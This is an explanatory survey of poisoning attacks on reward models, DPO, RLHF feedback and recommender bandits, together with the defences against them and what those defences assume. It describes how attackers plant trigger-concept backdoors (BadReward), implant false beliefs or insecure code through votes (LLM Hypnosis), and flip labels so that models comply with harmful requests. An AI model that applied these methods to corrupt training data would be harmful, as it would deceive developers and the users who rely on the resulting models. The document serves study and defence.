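An attacker who supplies the pictures that annotators compare can poison a reward model even if every annotator chooses honestly. VENOMREC, the attack on recommenders that read text and images, combined doctored products with false user histories. Image generators make it easier to test doctored content separately from false feedback, because one person can supply the pictures and another can judge them.

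### How pairwise choices become a score

Nobody can write a formula for a good picture or a helpful answer, so developers show people two outputs, ask which is better, and train a network, the reward model, to score the chosen outputs higher. They then use those scores as rewards to train the model that produces the pictures or answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Recommenders can also learn from pairwise choices, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*.

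The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers output $y$ to output $z$ with probability

$$\Pr(y \succ z) = \frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{R(y)} + e^{R(z)}} = \sigma\big(R(y) - R(z)\big),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

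Many reward models for pictures start from a public image network, the encoder, which turns each picture into a list of features $f$. The developer keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a small scoring part on top. If that part is a single weighted sum, $R = w^\top f$, each comparison changes the weights in proportion to

$$(1 - p)\,\big[f(\text{chosen}) - f(\text{rejected})\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice. The annotator decides only which picture counts as chosen. The size and direction of the change depend on the features, and the attacker can alter those. If the chosen picture has the features of a strawberry, the weights shift in favour of strawberries, whether or not the annotator could see one.

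Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen output relative to the rejected one, so poisoned comparisons can affect the generator directly.

### BadReward

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) designed an attack called BadReward, which they describe in *The Alignment Illusion*, a paper they have since revised. The attacker picks an ordinary word or phrase as a trigger and a concept that should appear whenever a user's prompt contains it. For example, he may want every request for fruit to produce strawberries. For each poisoned comparison:

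1. He generates a good picture of some other fruit, a worse picture of other fruit, and a picture of strawberries.
2. He alters the good picture slightly so that the encoder gives it nearly the same features as the strawberries.
3. He submits the altered picture and the worse one for annotation.
4. The annotators see a good picture of fruit next to a poor one and choose the good one.

The second step is the feature collision that Shafahi and colleagues used on classifiers, but with a fixed limit on how much any pixel may change (8 out of 255 in the main experiments).

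The genuine training data were 44,900 comparisons that the company Rapidata collected from crowd workers. Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data, or roughly 900 comparisons. They tested a reward model built on the encoder CLIP and another, ImageReward, built on BLIP. The table shows how often each reward model scored the picture with the concept higher than a picture without it, before and after poisoning.

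| Trigger and concept | CLIP-based model | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Traffic accident", blood | 26% → 98% | 8% → 90% |
| "Attractive lady", black skin | 44% → 97% | 35% → 98% |
| "CEO", baldness | 49% → 95% | 35% → 95% |
| "Fruit", strawberry | 56% → 100% | 52% → 98% |
| "Cat", anime style | 45% → 91% | 38% → 88% |
| "Old", eyeglasses | 51% → 90% | 54% → 89% |

The size of the lead varied more. After Duan and colleagues converted the scores to a 0-to-1 scale, pictures with the concept led by an average of 0.64 for strawberries under ImageReward but only 0.21 for anime cats.

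Feature collision often failed against classifiers under the same pixel limit. It suits this setting better because the encoder stays frozen and the attacker knows which encoder it is. The attacker also aims to promote a whole concept with about 900 examples, rather than change the classification of a single image.

### From a poisoned score to a poisoned generator

Duan and colleagues then trained two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using two methods, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the generator makes several pictures for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes pictures like the above-average ones more likely. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether each test picture contained the concept. The table shows how often the concept appeared.

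| Concept | SDXL: clean | DPO | GRPO | SD 3.5: clean | DPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood | 3% | 52% | 61% | 5% | 41% | 93% |
| Black skin | 2% | 88% | 52% | 2% | 88% | 68% |
| Baldness | 5% | 54% | 63% | 9% | 92% | 65% |
| Strawberry | 9% | 79% | 86% | 6% | 97% | 90% |
| Anime style | 4% | 83% | 53% | 0% | 16% | 2% |
| Eyeglasses | 27% | 97% | 84% | 8% | 92% | 88% |

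The paper's headline success rate of up to 96.88% comes from two runs that used DPO, which has no separate reward model. The best result through a poisoned reward model was 92.58%, for blood in pictures of traffic accidents.

Both tables come from the clean-label version of the attack. The paper also describes a version in which the attacker sets the labels and the preferred pictures show the concept openly. Duan and colleagues used that version to find out how many poisoned comparisons they needed. At the 8/255 limit, the clean-label version moved the reward model's scores even further than the attacker-labeled version did.

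The anime cats show that poisoning the reward model is not always enough. Both reward models scored anime cats higher in about nine out of ten comparisons, yet Stable Diffusion 3.5 hardly drew any after GRPO training. Duan and colleagues think this is probably because it almost never draws flat anime pictures. None of the 256 pictures from the clean model was in that style, and GRPO can only reinforce pictures that the generator makes. By contrast, about 5% of its accident pictures already contained blood. Training used groups of four pictures, so at that rate about one group in six would include a picture with blood that the reward model could score higher.

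### Were the labels really honest?

Duan and colleagues tested this in a blind study in which three people judged each of 120 pairs. The altered picture beat the worse one in 92% of pairs, and the annotators flagged only one altered picture as odd. Individual annotators chose the altered picture in 78% to 89% of pairs, so the 92% must be a combined verdict, such as a majority vote. A company that asks only one person about each pair would record the intended label somewhat less often.

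The paper calls this study a re-annotation, which suggests that the training comparisons already had the intended labels. If so, the experiments slightly overstate what the attacker would achieve with real annotators, because some of them would choose the other picture.

In the same study, when the preferred picture openly showed the concept, annotators still chose it over the worse picture in 71% of pairs and flagged none. An attacker could therefore submit good pictures of strawberries alongside poor pictures of other fruit and get the desired label about seven times in ten, without altering any pixels or knowing the encoder. Training a reward model on labels collected this way would show how much the hidden features add.

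In both cases, the annotators are honest, but the attacker can predict their answers because he chooses both pictures. He therefore has almost as much influence over the label as he would if he set it himself.

BadReward also requires the attacker to know the encoder and to get his pairs into the annotation process. Knowing the encoder is plausible when a developer builds on CLIP or BLIP, but less so when the developer trains a private one. Duan and colleagues assume the attacker can get his pairs into the annotation process, and do not claim to have verified this for any company. Many developers generate the comparison pictures themselves, which would leave an outsider no way to submit his own. Some also use AI judges instead of people, and Duan and colleagues did not test whether such a judge would choose the altered picture.

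### Correct answers about altered pictures

A related attack targets models that answer questions about pictures. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) consider an attacker who contributes comparisons between a better and a worse answer. The question, both answers and the preference are correct. The attacker changes only the picture, by amounts too small to notice. In one task, the attacker aims to make the trained model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden while still recognising real photographs of Biden.

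The attacker uses gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues developed for classifiers, so that training on the correct comparisons makes the false answer more likely. To keep the calculation manageable, he looks only one training step ahead. He then ranks the finished examples by how much each should help and submits the best ones.

Jian and Yang report success rates of up to 98% with 2% of the data poisoned. Their attacker needs the model's starting weights, which are public for open models. Unlike BadReward's attack, theirs doesn't rely on a trigger word, and the attacker doesn't need to alter the target pictures when someone uses the model.

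The answers being compared can pass on unwanted behavior even when nobody is attacking. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that seemingly neutral comparisons can make a model more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with its user). The sycophancy came from the models that wrote the paired answers. The paper tested only two model families, on factual multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

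### When the attacker has only a vote

Chatbot companies often let users vote answers up or down, and some use the votes as training labels. A malicious user controls these labels but does not write the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a user can still plant false information by writing prompts that make the model sometimes give a false answer and sometimes a true one, then voting for the false one. Controlling the prompts as well as the votes gives the user a good deal of influence over the content of the answers.

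Like a fake reader on a news site, who can't click on an article until it appears, the attacker can't vote for the false answer until the model gives it. If the model already gives that answer every time, his votes have little left to teach it.

Most of the tests trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 feedback records, 200 of them from the attacker. Hillel and colleagues then asked the model ordinary questions that didn't include the attacker's wording. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it chose the false one 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model also wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

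The attack was much weaker when the model had to generate a false claim in its own words. With up to 5,000 records, 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. With 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was probably easier to promote because the model could already write both secure and insecure code.

In another test, the attack worked better when the attacker wrote the answers himself. He again supplied 200 of 2,000 records, but attached his own answers to ordinary questions. The model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones. When an attacker controls only prompts and votes, the false answer follows a strangely worded prompt in the record, and the model seems partly to learn that the two go together.

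Hillel and colleagues used a training method designed for single votes in these tests. When they switched to DPO, the rates were 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. It is unclear from their wording whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. The 11% is far below the 65% in the main results, though they call the effects comparable.

### Flipping labels on other people's content

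An annotator who reverses her own judgments has even less influence over content, because someone else chooses the prompts and the answers. Wu and colleagues studied this attack on a language model, simulated robots, Atari games and a recommendation dataset. In the recommendation case, the annotator wants the reward model to score her product above others.

One of their methods uses gradients to estimate which flips would help the attacker most. A simpler one flips the comparisons that involve items most similar to the target, and it often works as well as the gradient method and sometimes better. It follows the same logic as Ma and colleagues' attack on a bandit's log, where records from similar readers had the most weight.

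In the language-model test, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to achieve a success rate of nearly 100%. In many other cases, Wu and colleagues needed to flip between 1% and 10%, and the results varied widely even within one kind of task. They measured success by the reward model's scores, but also reported a significant effect on a language model trained with the poisoned rewards.

How few flips could an attacker get away with? Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) answer this for reward models with fixed features in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two answers' features, and let $\theta_i$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. The best-fitting weights $w$ satisfy

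$$\sum_i \sigma(w^\top d_i)\, d_i = \sum_i \theta_i\, d_i.$$

The labels appear only in the sum on the right, so two sets of labels that give the same sum produce the same reward model. The attacker can use whichever set needs fewer changes.

Suppose the only feature is an answer's length, in hundreds of words. The attacker plans to flip four comparisons that the longer answer lost, each between answers that differ in length by one unit. This changes the sum by four. Flipping one such comparison between answers that differ by four units changes the sum by the same amount and produces exactly the same reward model.

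In general, if $\theta^O$ holds the original labels and $\theta^A$ the labels in a planned attack, the cheapest equivalent attack solves

$$\min_{\zeta} \|\zeta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \zeta_i d_i = \sum_i (\theta^A_i - \theta^O_i)\, d_i, \qquad 0 \le \theta^O_i + \zeta_i \le 1,$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the change to label $i$. Standard software can solve this linear program. The savings are largest when there are many more comparisons than features, because the attacker then has many ways to reach the same sum. Kusaka and colleagues also derive upper and lower limits on the cost. For the five comparisons in the example, taken alone, their lower limit is exactly one flip.

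The theory allows an attacker to change labels by fractions, such as from 0 to 0.3. In practice, the attacker could approximate this only if several people judged each pair. The theory also assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, which an ordinary annotator cannot.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) reached a similar result for a simplified form of DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They consider the model that the attacker wants and calculate how strongly the genuine comparisons would pull training away from it. Call this pull $g^\dagger$. Each flip adds a fixed vector of length at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a setting of DPO, so an exact attack needs at least

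$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2}{2\beta}$$

flips. Even deciding whether some set of flips cancels the pull is computationally hard in general, and for some datasets no set does. Yang, Xu and Lai also show how to certify that no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

The pull is a sum over all the genuine comparisons, so doubling the amount of similar data roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. This is compatible with Hillel and colleagues' finding that success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned records. In their test with false financial news, 100 poisoned records still produced a success rate of 73% when mixed with 10,000 genuine ones. Genuine feedback about recipes or poetry has almost no effect on a model's output about the stock market, so an attacker targeting one narrow subject has to outweigh only the genuine feedback on that subject, and there may be hardly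 any.

### Learning a preference without acting on it

A model can learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still rarely act on it. Wu, Hong and colleagues found this in DPO runs reported in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026). Their attacker had more control than any annotator, because he supplied 10% of the comparisons and wrote both answers in each. The preferred answer included an unrequested negative opinion about AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without it.

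| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned training pairs on which the model gave the attacker's answer the higher probability | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that drew a negative opinion | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |

Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains on the relative probability of two answers. A model that gives the preferred answer a one-in-a-million chance and the rejected one a one-in-a-billion chance has learned the preference, but it will almost never write either answer. When they trained other models to imitate poisoned answers directly, 82% to 100% of new test prompts produced the intended behaviour.

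The results for reward models are also mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. They added the phrase to randomly chosen comparisons and reversed the labels. Flipping 5% of the labels had no meaningful effect with a reward model and PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, but flipping 2% with DPO gave a 100% success rate on a small model.

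The reward-model attack failed on its own but worked once the attacker had also poisoned an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitates example answers. Poisoning only that earlier stage also failed, because clean preference training afterwards suppressed the harmful behaviour. The combination probably works for the reason that also explains the anime cats, which is that a poisoned reward can strengthen only behaviour the model already sometimes shows. The earlier poisoning provides that behaviour.

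DPO was very vulnerable in Sanderson and colleagues' tests and in most of Duan and colleagues', but not in Hillel and colleagues' tests or the BenchDoor runs. The studies used different models, data and goals, so they can't show which difference matters most. One possible explanation is that a fixed phrase is easier to learn from than a broad subject such as AI. Another is that models already tend to comply with requests but don't usually volunteer opinions about AI.

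### Rewards that need no preferences

Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it robust to poisoned preference data in their setting. GRPO is not robust in general, since Duan and colleagues poisoned image generators trained with it. The source of the reward matters more than the algorithm. Duan and colleagues took their rewards from a model trained on human preferences, which the attacker could exploit.

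Developers can instead have a program calculate the reward, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or by running tests on code. This training uses no preference labels, so an attacker has none to flip or influence at that stage. The attacker might still tamper with the answer key or the tests, or poison another stage of training. Developers still need human judgments for questions of taste, such as which of two pictures people will like better, because a simple rule cannot decide them.

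The table shows how each attack divides control of the content and the label.

| Attack | Who controls the content | Who controls the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duan and colleagues, clean-label BadReward | The attacker, who supplies both pictures | Honest annotators |
| Jian and Yang, altered pictures | The attacker, who changes only the picture | The attacker submits it, but it is correct |
| Hillel and colleagues, votes on a chatbot's answers | The model writes the answers, and the attacker writes the prompts | The attacker |
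| Wu and colleagues, Kusaka and colleagues, and Yang, Xu and Lai, flipped labels | Someone else | The attacker, on some existing comparisons |
| Sanderson and colleagues, flipped labels with a trigger phrase | Someone else, except for the added phrase | The attacker, on the poisoned comparisons |
| Wu, Hong and colleagues, DPO runs | The attacker | The attacker |

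## Which defences limit these attacks, and what do they assume?

Most defences with proven guarantees assume a limit on the attacker, such as a cap on the total change to the rewards or on the number of fake accounts, and bound the damage that any attacker within that limit can cause. With some of these defences, attacks on bandits that used to need only small changes to the rewards need far larger ones. But nearly all of them protect a recommender's overall performance, and an attacker can often promote one item without lowering that performance much.

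### Bandits that tolerate altered rewards

Suppose an attacker changes the reward at visit $t$ by $c_t$. The corruption budget $C$ is the most he can change in total over $T$ visits:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |c_t| \le C.$$

Jun and colleagues measured their attack on UCB in the same way. In the two-article example, the attack had to change rewards by a total of about 99 to keep the worse article on display for nearly all of a million visits.

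He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, designed a bandit called CW-OFUL that is much harder to mislead. It learns one set of $d$ weights for all articles and, like LinUCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty. In ordinary ridge regression, a false reward does the most damage when its record resembles few earlier ones, because little else in the log contradicts it. CW-OFUL gives such records less weight:

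$$w_t = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{x_t^\top V_t^{-1} x_t}}\right\}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} w_i\, x_i x_i^\top.$$

The square root is the same measure of uncertainty as in LinUCB's bonus. With these weights, a change of $c_t$ adds at most $\alpha|c_t|$ to the error in the site's estimates, so the whole attack adds at most $\alpha C$. He et al. set $\alpha$ to roughly $\sigma\sqrt{d}/C$, which limits the attack's effect to about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, similar to the error from ordinary noise. The site widens its bonuses to allow for both.

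On the earlier site where every context is the number 1 and $\lambda = 1$, a noise level of $\sigma = 0.5$ and a budget of 5 give $\alpha = 0.1$. The first record gets a weight of 0.1, and the weights reach 1 after about 180 records, which together count as much as 99 records at full weight. The site therefore learns more slowly at the start, when Jun and colleagues' attacker did most of his editing.

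Ignoring constants and logarithms, CW-OFUL's regret is at most $d\sqrt{T} + dC$. An earlier algorithm, from *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021), had a limit of $d\sqrt{T} + dC\sqrt{T}$. With ten features ($d$), a million visits ($T$) and a budget of 100 ($C$), the limits are 11,000 for CW-OFUL and about a million for the earlier algorithm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed a million, so the older limit gives no useful guarantee in this example.

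### How much more does the attacker need?

An attacker who wants a site to choose the wrong article on most of its $T$ visits has to raise the site's regret in proportion to $T$. If the bound on regret contains the attacker's budget $C$ only as an added term, $C$ also has to grow in proportion to $T$.

Suppose the two-article site describes its articles as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that $d = 2$, and their true rewards differ by 0.3. Choosing the wrong article on half of a million visits loses 150,000 in reward. Setting $2\sqrt{T} + 2C$ equal to that loss gives a budget of $C = 74{,}000$.

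| Budget the attacker needs | 1,000,000 visits | 100,000,000 visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary UCB | 99 | 133 |
| CW-OFUL, if the site knows the budget | 74,000 | 7.5 million |
| CW-OFUL, if the site does not know it | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The figures for CW-OFUL leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are a better guide to how the budget grows than to its exact size.

The last row is lower because the site needs $C$, or an upper limit on it, to set $\alpha$. If the site has neither, He and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ for a budget of $\sqrt{T}$. Regret then stays around $d\sqrt{T}$ up to that budget, and there is no useful guarantee beyond it. They also prove that other algorithms have the same problem. If an algorithm's regret without an attack is at most $R$, there are cases in which a budget of order $R/d$ makes its regret grow in proportion to $T$.

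A site can prepare for a larger attack budget, but its regret may then be higher even if nobody attacks. On the two-article site, preparing for a budget of 50,000 raises the limit on regret over a million visits from 2,000 to 102,000.

Low regret does not rule out a successful promotion, either. With ten features and a million visits, a regret of 10,000 would allow the site to show, on every visit, an article whose expected reward is 0.01 lower than the best one's. In the Yahoo log, only about 3% of displays drew a click, so that article could be a third less popular than the best one. An attacker who targets a rare kind of reader has even more freedom, because those readers' few visits add little to the total regret.

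CW-OFUL's guarantee also covers fake readers on a site that records responses only to articles it displayed. Each fake response changes a reward by at most 1, so 500 fake visits use at most 500 of the budget. The guarantee does not cover a restaurant app that lets a fake account rate any restaurant, because the proof assumes the bandit chose the arm in every record.

### Does the attacker see the site's choice first?

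CW-OFUL's guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the chosen article and the genuine reward before changing anything. Jun and colleagues, Liu and Shroff, and Garcelon and colleagues all assume that their reward attackers have this advantage.

The first robust bandits, such as those in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), assume that the attacker sets his changes for every article before the site chooses one. The largest change in each round counts against his budget, even if the site never displays that article. To lower a rival article's reward by 0.8 whenever it appears, he has to commit to that change in every round, which uses 800,000 of his budget over a million rounds. The site also has to choose partly at random, since he could otherwise predict its choice from the log.

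One defence runs several copies of a learner and sends each visit to one of them at random, choosing some copies only rarely. If the attacker can change feedback by a total of 100, a copy that receives one visit in a hundred will receive about 1 of that change on average, because the attacker cannot tell which visits it will learn from. When a copy that receives few visits rejects an article, the copies that receive more must reject it too. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) improved on this by giving every apparently bad article a small share of the displays, so that genuine feedback can correct a false early impression.

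*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) covers attackers who can see which article the system chooses. Its method, Robust Phased Elimination, spreads displays across articles so that no single record has much influence. The method must show the same articles many times, so it does not suit a site where the context changes with every reader.

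The table gives the limits on regret when the site does not know the budget. $K$ is the number of articles and $\Delta$ is the gap in true reward between the best article and the next best. The first two limits are as stated in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2021). All rows omit constants, and the last three also omit logarithms.

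| | Attacker sees the choice first? | Handles changing contexts? | Limit on regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lykouris and colleagues | No | No | $\frac{KC + \log T}{\Delta}\log(KT)$ |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | No | $KC + \frac{(\log T)^2}{\Delta}$ |
| *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* | Yes | No | $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Yes | No | $\sqrt{dT} + d^{3/2}C + C^2$ |
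| He and colleagues | Yes | Yes | $d\sqrt{T}$ if $C \le \sqrt{T}$ |

With 20 articles and a million visits, $KC$ reaches a million at a budget of 50,000, whereas $KC^2$ reaches it at about 220. So a site that does not know the budget is much easier to attack if the attacker can see its choices.

Wang, Xu and Wang's attack on Robust Phased Elimination is consistent with this guarantee. The attack needs a budget $C$ that grows roughly as $T^{4/5}$, and $C^2$ exceeds $T$ once $C$ is above $\sqrt{T}$.

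*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) extends protection against altered rewards to contextual bandits that don't assume a linear model, but its settings depend on $C$. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports simulations in which the regret of ordinary algorithms rose quickly even under small attacks.

### False contexts and swapped articles

There is also a guarantee against false contexts with genuine rewards, but it covers only very small attacks. Ding and colleagues noticed that a false context has the same effect on a linear model as a changed reward. If the true context is $x$ and the site stores $\tilde{x}$, the reward is

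$$r = x^\top\theta + \eta = \tilde{x}^\top\theta + (x - \tilde{x})^\top\theta + \eta.$$

The middle term acts like a change the attacker made to the reward. In the earlier example, the attacker reported a context of 1 as 4, and a good article's reward stayed at 0.8. If the context had really been 4, the reward would have been 3.2, so the false context does as much harm as subtracting 2.4 from the reward.

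Their algorithm, RobustBandit, widens LinUCB's bonus to allow for a guessed budget. It divides the visits into periods and restarts LinUCB in each one. A second bandit chooses the guess for each period, according to how much reward earlier guesses brought in. The attacker can know all of this, but he must keep every reported context within a fixed length. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

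$$d^{1/2}(C+1)\,T^{3/4} + d^{3/2}\,C\,T^{1/4}.$$

With ten features and a million visits, this limit reaches a million at a budget of 9. In Garcelon and colleagues' test on Jester, the attacker inflated the context each time LinUCB chose something other than a target, which happened about 16,000 times, so the total change was almost certainly far above 9.

Ding and colleagues tested RobustBandit with a budget of 100. At that budget their formula gives a limit of about ten million, so their proof does not explain the results. RobustBandit still had lower regret than LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling and a greedy algorithm. A version that never restarts did even better, but it has no proof. Both attacks the paper describes alter rewards and were designed for ordinary bandits, so the tests are weak evidence of how RobustBandit would handle false contexts or an attacker who adapts to the defence.

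The same rewriting should also work for CW-OFUL. If it does, the site could withstand a total change of about 1,000 to the contexts over a million visits, instead of 9. He et al. claim the guarantee only for altered rewards, so someone would need to write out the proof for altered contexts and test it.

When an attacker swaps the article a site chose for a different one, the recorded reward is again wrong by a limited amount. Liu and Lai describe an algorithm, MOUCB, that withstands such swaps on sites that don't use context. Its regret grows either logarithmically with the number of rounds or in proportion to the total amount of manipulation.

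### A vote among many recommenders

Rating-based recommenders need a different defence because fake profiles add whole rows of ratings. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains many recommenders, each on the ratings of a random group of $s$ users. By default, each recommender votes for one item per user in its group. PORE then shows each user the ten items with the most votes for that user. If there are few fake accounts, many of the groups contain none.

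Jia and colleagues calculate how many items are certain to stay on a user's list whatever the fake accounts rate. Only groups that include her can vote on her list. With $n$ genuine users and $e$ fake accounts, every possible group that included her before the attack is joined, on average, by

$$\frac{\binom{n+e-1}{s-1}}{\binom{n-1}{s-1}} - 1$$

new groups that include her and at least one fake account. The calculation assumes that the attacker controls every vote from the new groups.

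MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, and the default group size is 500. One fake account gives the attacker 9 votes for every 100 genuine ones, and ten give 137. Suppose a site shows three films instead of ten. For one user, films A, B and C have 30, 20 and 12 of every 100 genuine votes, and the next three films have 8, 6 and 5.

To remove C, the attacker has to raise only one film above 12 votes. To remove B as well, he has to raise two films above 20, which takes more than 26 votes. Removing all three takes more than 71 votes.

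| Fake accounts | Attacker's votes per 100 genuine ones | Films certain to stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 9 to 19 | 2 |
| 3 to 6 | 30 to 68 | 1 |
| 7 or more | 83 or more | 0 |

A list of ten is harder to replace completely, but with groups of 500, the guarantee still covers at most 27 fake accounts, or 0.45% of users, even if all the genuine votes go to one film. Huang and colleagues used about 300 fake accounts on the same dataset. Groups of 100 would raise the maximum to 146, but each recommender would learn from less data.

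PORE caused little loss of accuracy in the published tests. On MovieLens-1M, the share of recommended films that matched users' held-out ratings fell from 27.0% to 26.3% with one type of recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% with another. However, those tests used groups of 1,000, for which the guarantee ends at 13 fake accounts. Computing time is a larger drawback, since the main experiments trained 100,000 recommenders.

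The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and every genuine rating. It assumes that the original ratings were clean and that the attacker only adds accounts, so it does not cover attacks such as CREAT that change real users' histories.

This defence also does not stop an attacker from promoting a film. Even if nine of a user's ten recommended films are certain to stay, the attacker's film can take the tenth place, and this could happen on every user's list. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a limit on how many users see a promoted item.

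### Finding the fake accounts

A site can try to remove fake accounts before training. In an early example that Jia and colleagues cite, Burke and colleagues (2006) used features of each user's ratings to train a classifier to recognise fakes. This defence assumes that fake and genuine accounts rate items differently, but an attacker who knows which features the classifier uses can copy genuine behaviour.

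Detection can help, but in Fang and colleagues' Yelp test with 58 fake accounts, the hit rate after filtering was still about 30 times the rate without an attack. Newer attacks are harder to catch. RAGAN trains its profiles against a detector, IndirectAD uses fewer accounts, and CREAT needs no fake accounts.

False alarms also limit how strict a site can be. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. On Yelp's 11,534 users, deleting every flagged account would remove 52 of the 58 fakes but also about 115 real people. Giving flagged ratings less weight would do less harm, but would leave the attacker some influence.

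### Filtering correctly labelled poisons

A clean-label poison made by feature collision is correctly labelled, but its features resemble those of another class. If a picture of a dog is given the features of a fish, most of the pictures nearest to it in the network's feature space are fish. In *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-Label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) therefore remove a training picture if its label differs from the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, they reported that this removed more than 99% of the poisons from two attacks of this kind without harming the model's performance.

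An attacker who knew of the filter could try to place many poisons close together, so that they are one another's neighbours. With 50 poisons around one target, $k$ would have to be about 100 for genuine fish to be the majority of neighbours. But with a large $k$, the filter could remove genuine pictures from small classes.

The filter is much less effective against gradient matching, which does not need to place a poison's features near the target's. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were spread among the clean pictures, and that filters did little better than guessing. They also tried differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example, but they could only reduce the attack's success rate below 15% by losing more than 20% in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

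Majority voting can provide a guarantee that holds however the attacker makes the poisons. PORE is based on a method for classifiers that trains each network on a random sample of the data and takes a majority vote. But most of the samples must be free of poison. If 1% of the training pictures are poisoned, as in MetaPoison's main test, a sample of 69 pictures has only about a 50% chance of being clean, and networks trained on so few pictures would be poor classifiers.

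### Training on preferences that someone may have flipped

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence for DPO that does not try to find the flipped labels. It relies on the same fact as their attack on a simplified form of DPO, which is that flipping comparison $i$ shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector. The length of that vector is

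$$s_i = \beta\,\|v_i\|_2,$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features. The length is the same whichever answer the label favours, so a developer can calculate it from the poisoned data. If the attacker can flip at most $m$ labels, the defence removes the $m$ comparisons with the largest scores before training. A softer version keeps them but reduces their weight.

Trimming the highest-scoring comparisons limits the harm from the remaining flips, but the discarded comparisons are mostly genuine unless the attacker flipped the same ones. Suppose the attacker can flip ten of 1,000 comparisons, of which ten have a score of 2 and the rest have a score of 0.2. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 0.020. Trimming the ten highest-scoring comparisons reduces this to about 0.002, but discarding them may itself shift the average gradient by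 up to 0.022.

The paper's limit for trimmed training is never lower than the simple limit for ordinary DPO, because its formula includes the sum of the discarded scores. The real effect of discarding them may be much smaller than the formula allows for, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

In their main experiments, Yang, Xu and Lai used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 30% of them, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how much each model's preferences among candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference.

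| | Ordinary DPO | Soft version | Trimming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker flips the highest-scoring comparisons | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Attacker flips comparisons to reach a chosen model | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

In the second test, all three methods also included a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

The defence achieved the first result knowing the exact number of flips. It removed the comparisons with the highest scores, which were the ones the attacker had flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes mainly from training on less data. Against an attacker with a specific goal, trimming reduced the difference by only 9%. Neither attack was designed to evade trimming, which an attacker could do by flipping comparisons that score just below the cut-off.

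The developer also has to guess how many labels the attacker flipped. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, training loses more genuine data. Across three datasets, the versions with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. When the attacker flipped fewer, the defence could do more harm than the attack. Many of the successful preference attacks flipped or added far less than 20%.

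The proof covers only flipped labels, and an attack such as BadReward may not need any.
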